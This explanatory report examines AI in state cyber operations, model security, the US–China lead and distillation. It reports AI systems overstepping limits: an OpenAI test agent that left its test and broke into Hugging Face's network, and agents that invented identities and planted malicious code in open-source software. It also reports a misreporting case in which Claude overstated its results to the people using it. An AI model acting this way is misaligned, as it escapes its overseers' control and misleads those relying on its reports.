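Attackers therefore seem to have adopted AI first for the early stages of an intrusion, where a mistake may only mean that a phishing email goes unanswered. A mistake once they are inside the network can end months of work.

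### From writing emails to running attacks

The strongest public evidence that a state had gone further came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including searching for flaws, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data, while people made a few important decisions.

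This comes close to what Haugh described in answers 83 and 85, with AI finding flaws and doing work that had needed skilled operators. But Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims. Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out the technical traces that would let others verify the attack or look for it in their own networks. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its models were powerful and that it could catch people who misused them. Its account is compatible with McCormack's, since he said only that such use was uncommon.

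In August 2026 Joyce, who had left government, described a much bigger change than better English. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws, with some safeguards loosened. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, left the test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It reached internal datasets and login details, according to *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026). Joyce called this a "watershed moment" and compared it to the Morris Worm, a program that disrupted thousands of computers in 1988. He said language models could now understand programs and networks well enough to find flaws to exploit.

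Dave Luber, who succeeded Joyce at the NSA, warned that advanced AI might enable many more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute later reported incidents in which AI agents invented online identities and tried to insert malicious code into open-source software, which anyone can use and help to write.

No foreign government was behind the Hugging Face break-in, but it is strong evidence of what AI tools can do, because the agent got into a real company's network rather than a practice one. It also weakens the idea that AI is useful mainly for gaining initial access. Luber's warning about who will use such tools is still a forecast. A small group might obtain an equally capable model and still lack the patience or knowledge to stay hidden, an ability McCormack considers the mark of the best state hackers.

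### More flaws to exploit, and to fix

Haugh expected AI to improve the search for flaws, and it has. Hackers are using AI to find them, according to AFCEA's account of McCormack's talk, and Joyce took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that AI agents can exploit them too. The number of flaws being found was already growing. Haugh said in June 2024 that researchers had found more than 20,000 a year since 2021, and 29,000 in 2023, Tucker reported. He did not attribute the increase to AI in that remark.

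Attacks do not necessarily rise as fast as the number of flaws found. Many of the people looking for flaws work for software companies or report to them, which lets the companies fix what they find. Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that become public. But if AI finds many more flaws and that share stays the same, the number they exploit will still grow.

Attackers can also use a published flaw against anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. Jamison reported that Joyce and Luber warned AI could greatly shorten the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack. A town's water utility with one IT employee might once have had several weeks to install an update. If attackers need only a day, the utility can be exposed even though the software's maker did everything right.

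Haugh's most confident forecast, that AI would be a force multiplier for defenders, is harder to judge. Joyce said in January 2024 that AI was "absolutely making us better at finding malicious activity". Five months later Brian Hermann, who ran cybersecurity programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency, estimated that software could automate about 75 per cent of the Pentagon's cybersecurity work. According to Tucker, he said the Pentagon was "not real close at all" to reaching that figure. One reason was that the Pentagon kept its data in separate systems, which made it hard for any tool to detect the full extent of an attack.

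McCormack thinks attackers have the advantage for now in trying out AI, because they "can afford to be wrong a little more often", though he expects defenders to work it out. A phishing team loses almost nothing if its chatbot writes ninety-nine useless emails for every good one. A hospital cannot accept that error rate from security software that disconnects suspicious computers, because one of them may be running the intensive care ward.

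## How did he rate China's and Russia's AI, and what response did he want?

In July 2023, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Haugh, in question 88, to assess the AI capabilities of America's adversaries and closest competitors. Haugh replied that China and Russia were both pursuing AI for military decision-making, weapons systems and autonomous vehicles. He added that China had spent the past decade building "a robust framework to bolster its AI" and had contributed to the field worldwide. He wrote nothing more about Russia's AI, and ended by saying that intelligence on these threats needed to keep improving.

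When the committee asked about these countries' capabilities, Haugh mostly described what they were trying to develop. Russia's pursuit of autonomous vehicles, for example, doesn't show whether it has one that can cross rough ground without a driver. A "robust framework" could mean research money, good universities or a national plan. He also gave no measure of the gap with the United States, so answer 88 is consistent with China being five years behind or slightly ahead.

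At his hearing on 20 July, Haugh said the United States had an edge over China in AI, according to TechCentral, which paraphrased him without giving the size of the edge. He also called China the "most capable competitor that we have in cyberspace", but he was referring to its hacking and spying, not its AI.

### Surveillance for export

Haugh told the senators that China had focused much of its AI on controlling information at home. "It's about facial recognition, it's about dominating the population," he said. He warned that Beijing might export these tools, as it had exported technology from the Great Firewall, its system for censoring the internet. He said any country thinking of partnering with China should weigh that threat.

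A city that buys Chinese cameras, facial recognition software and a database to connect them can find a missing child faster, but its police can also list everyone who attended a protest. If the supplier maintains the system remotely, its staff may be able to see the footage too. In the remarks TechCentral quotes, Haugh did not say whether he was worried about repression by the buyer, spying by the supplier, or both.

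Later evidence supports his concern about exports. In November 2025 Biometric Update described a report that found Chinese firms had marketed facial recognition, data systems and "smart city" policing technology to more than 80 countries, though the number using these systems may be smaller. An American lead in AI overall would not necessarily stop this trade, because China can sell good surveillance systems without having the world's best chatbot.

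### Guarding American models

In June 2024 Haugh summed up the response he wanted as "cybersecurity for AI and AI for cybersecurity", according to AFCEA. That meant protecting the country's "competitive advantage in AI from foreign cyber attacks" and using AI to defend American networks.

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that a company sets while training it. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but copying its weights is cheap. A thief with the weights and enough computer chips could run the model without paying to develop it, and could try to remove its safeguards. A saboteur might tamper with the training data so that a model meant to detect malicious software ignores one kind of it.

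The NSA's AI Security Center was meant to counter such threats. Haugh inherited it from Paul Nakasone, who announced it in September 2023. An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Nakasone said America's advantage in AI "should not be taken for granted".

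In July 2024 Haugh said the centre's staff were finding flaws in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and studying how to secure them and how foreign states could attack them, Defense One reported. They also published unclassified guidance, particularly for smaller companies that owned valuable technology but lacked the infrastructure of the big AI firms. A twenty-person company with a new model for reading radar images, for instance, might have nobody working full time on security. In September Haugh told a conference that the centre should help protect intellectual property and defend models "to ensure that they're being used properly", according to the Department of Defense.

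The centre mainly gave advice. In these remarks, Haugh listed its publications and partnerships but no thefts it had prevented, and companies could ignore its guidance.

### Putting AI to work

Haugh also wanted his own organisations to use AI far more. At his other confirmation hearing, on 12 July 2023, he praised the NSA's "record of success in applying artificial intelligence" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2023). Cyber Command had further to go. In his written answers that month, he said it was most advanced in using AI built into commercial products. He thought the data and computing power it needed for current operations largely existed already, in its own systems and the NSA's.

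The command's 2024 AI task force was supposed to replace this "opportunistic" use of AI with a systematic approach. It was also supposed to counter AI threats, supply AI tools for military operations and help the rest of the national security system adopt AI. Haugh placed it inside the Cyber National Mission Force, the command's largest operational organisation, so that the force's commander, Major General Lorna Mahlock, could call on the task force's experts when she had "a hard problem". The task force also planned to speed up a five-year AI roadmap that Congress had requested, according to GovCIO Media.

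At the NSA, more than 7,000 analysts had started using generative AI in the year to July 2024, for intelligence, cybersecurity and office work. The agency had over 170 AI projects. Haugh said about ten of them had to be "awesome" for the sake of national security, while the other 160 gave staff a chance to experiment. (GovCIO Media calls all 170 "generative AI" projects, but in the words Defense One quotes, Haugh said only "AI", and the NSA had used older kinds for decades.)

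He called the analysts' feedback "overwhelmingly positive" but did not name the ten critical projects or say how much time the tools saved or whether they had helped catch any intruders. An analyst may like a chatbot that summarises intercepted messages and still miss an important message it left out. The figures are good evidence that the NSA was trying AI widely, but not that it was defending the country better.

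### How big is the American lead?

When Haugh argued for guarding American models, he assumed they were ahead. They still are in late 2026, but only by months. The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so China led the US by about three months among models that anyone can download.

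The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared models' hacking and defence abilities. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested slightly older Chinese models that summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

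These estimates partly depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make it look better than it is. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. That could make the American lead larger than it appears, but Chinese companies can have unreleased models too.

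The United States has a much clearer lead in computing power, which spies can't copy the way they can copy a model's weights. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

### Copying a model without stealing it

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, warned that Chinese companies were copying American models. In a joint advisory, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

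Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company might send an American model 100,000 programming problems, save the solutions and the reasoning behind them, and train its own model to produce similar work. It does not need access to the American model's weights. The technique is common and often legitimate, but the agencies said these companies had broken the American firms' terms of use and evaded their regional restrictions. Some bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", which made the requests hard to trace, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions.

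The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development and said it had made that development much faster and cheaper. They wrote, for example, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 is an earlier version of the model that now leads Raschka's open-weight list. It is harder to establish that distillation is the core than that the copying happened, because even millions of exchanges don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without them.

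Tighter security for the weights would not stop distillation, because the copying happens through the same service that paying customers use. The agencies recommended watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. But a Chinese company can also buy records of other people's conversations with an American model, in which case the American company would see only ordinary customers asking ordinary questions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this method as harder to prevent than direct copying.

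### Is it still worth guarding American models?

Suppose a Russian intelligence unit wants AI to help it break into a power company. It could easily subscribe to a leading American model, but the developer might close its account, and stealing the model's weights would be difficult. The unit can instead download GLM-5.3 and run it on its own computers. It then doesn't have to develop a sophisticated model itself, which ODNI identified in 2024 as one of the obstacles for foreign propagandists.

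Such a model is already useful to hackers. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying patches that had not yet reached users. Safeguards are also weak. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if Z.ai trained a later version to refuse such tasks, users could modify their own copies to remove the refusals.

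In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the agencies as believing that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, and agrees. (Mythos is a powerful Anthropic model.) On this view, guarding American models keeps today's best tools from adversaries only until similar ones are free to download.

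There are still good reasons to guard American models. If the agencies are right about distillation, Chinese models are close behind partly because American companies have guarded theirs badly, and stopping the copying would widen the gap. If Chinese developers could have done nearly as well alone, stopping it would achieve much less. The public evidence does not settle which is true, though the answer matters a great deal for Haugh's strategy.

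Theft of the weights could also do more damage than distillation. Outsiders cannot query a model that a company uses only internally, so they cannot distil it directly, but a spy who stole its weights could skip the months of delay. China's smaller share of computing power would limit how widely it could use the stolen model, though a single hacking team might need little computing power. Sabotage is a separate danger, because China's publishing a good model would not protect an American agency that relies on a tampered one.

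A lead of a few months can also help defenders if they use it. A software company that gets a better model six months before its attackers can use it to find and fix flaws in its own programs first. To benefit in the same way, the military needs to buy new tools quickly, and Haugh complained in June 2024 that its existing processes "move slower than the rate of innovation and change". If the Pentagon takes two years to buy a tool that is six months ahead, attackers will have had something as good for eighteen months by the time it arrives.
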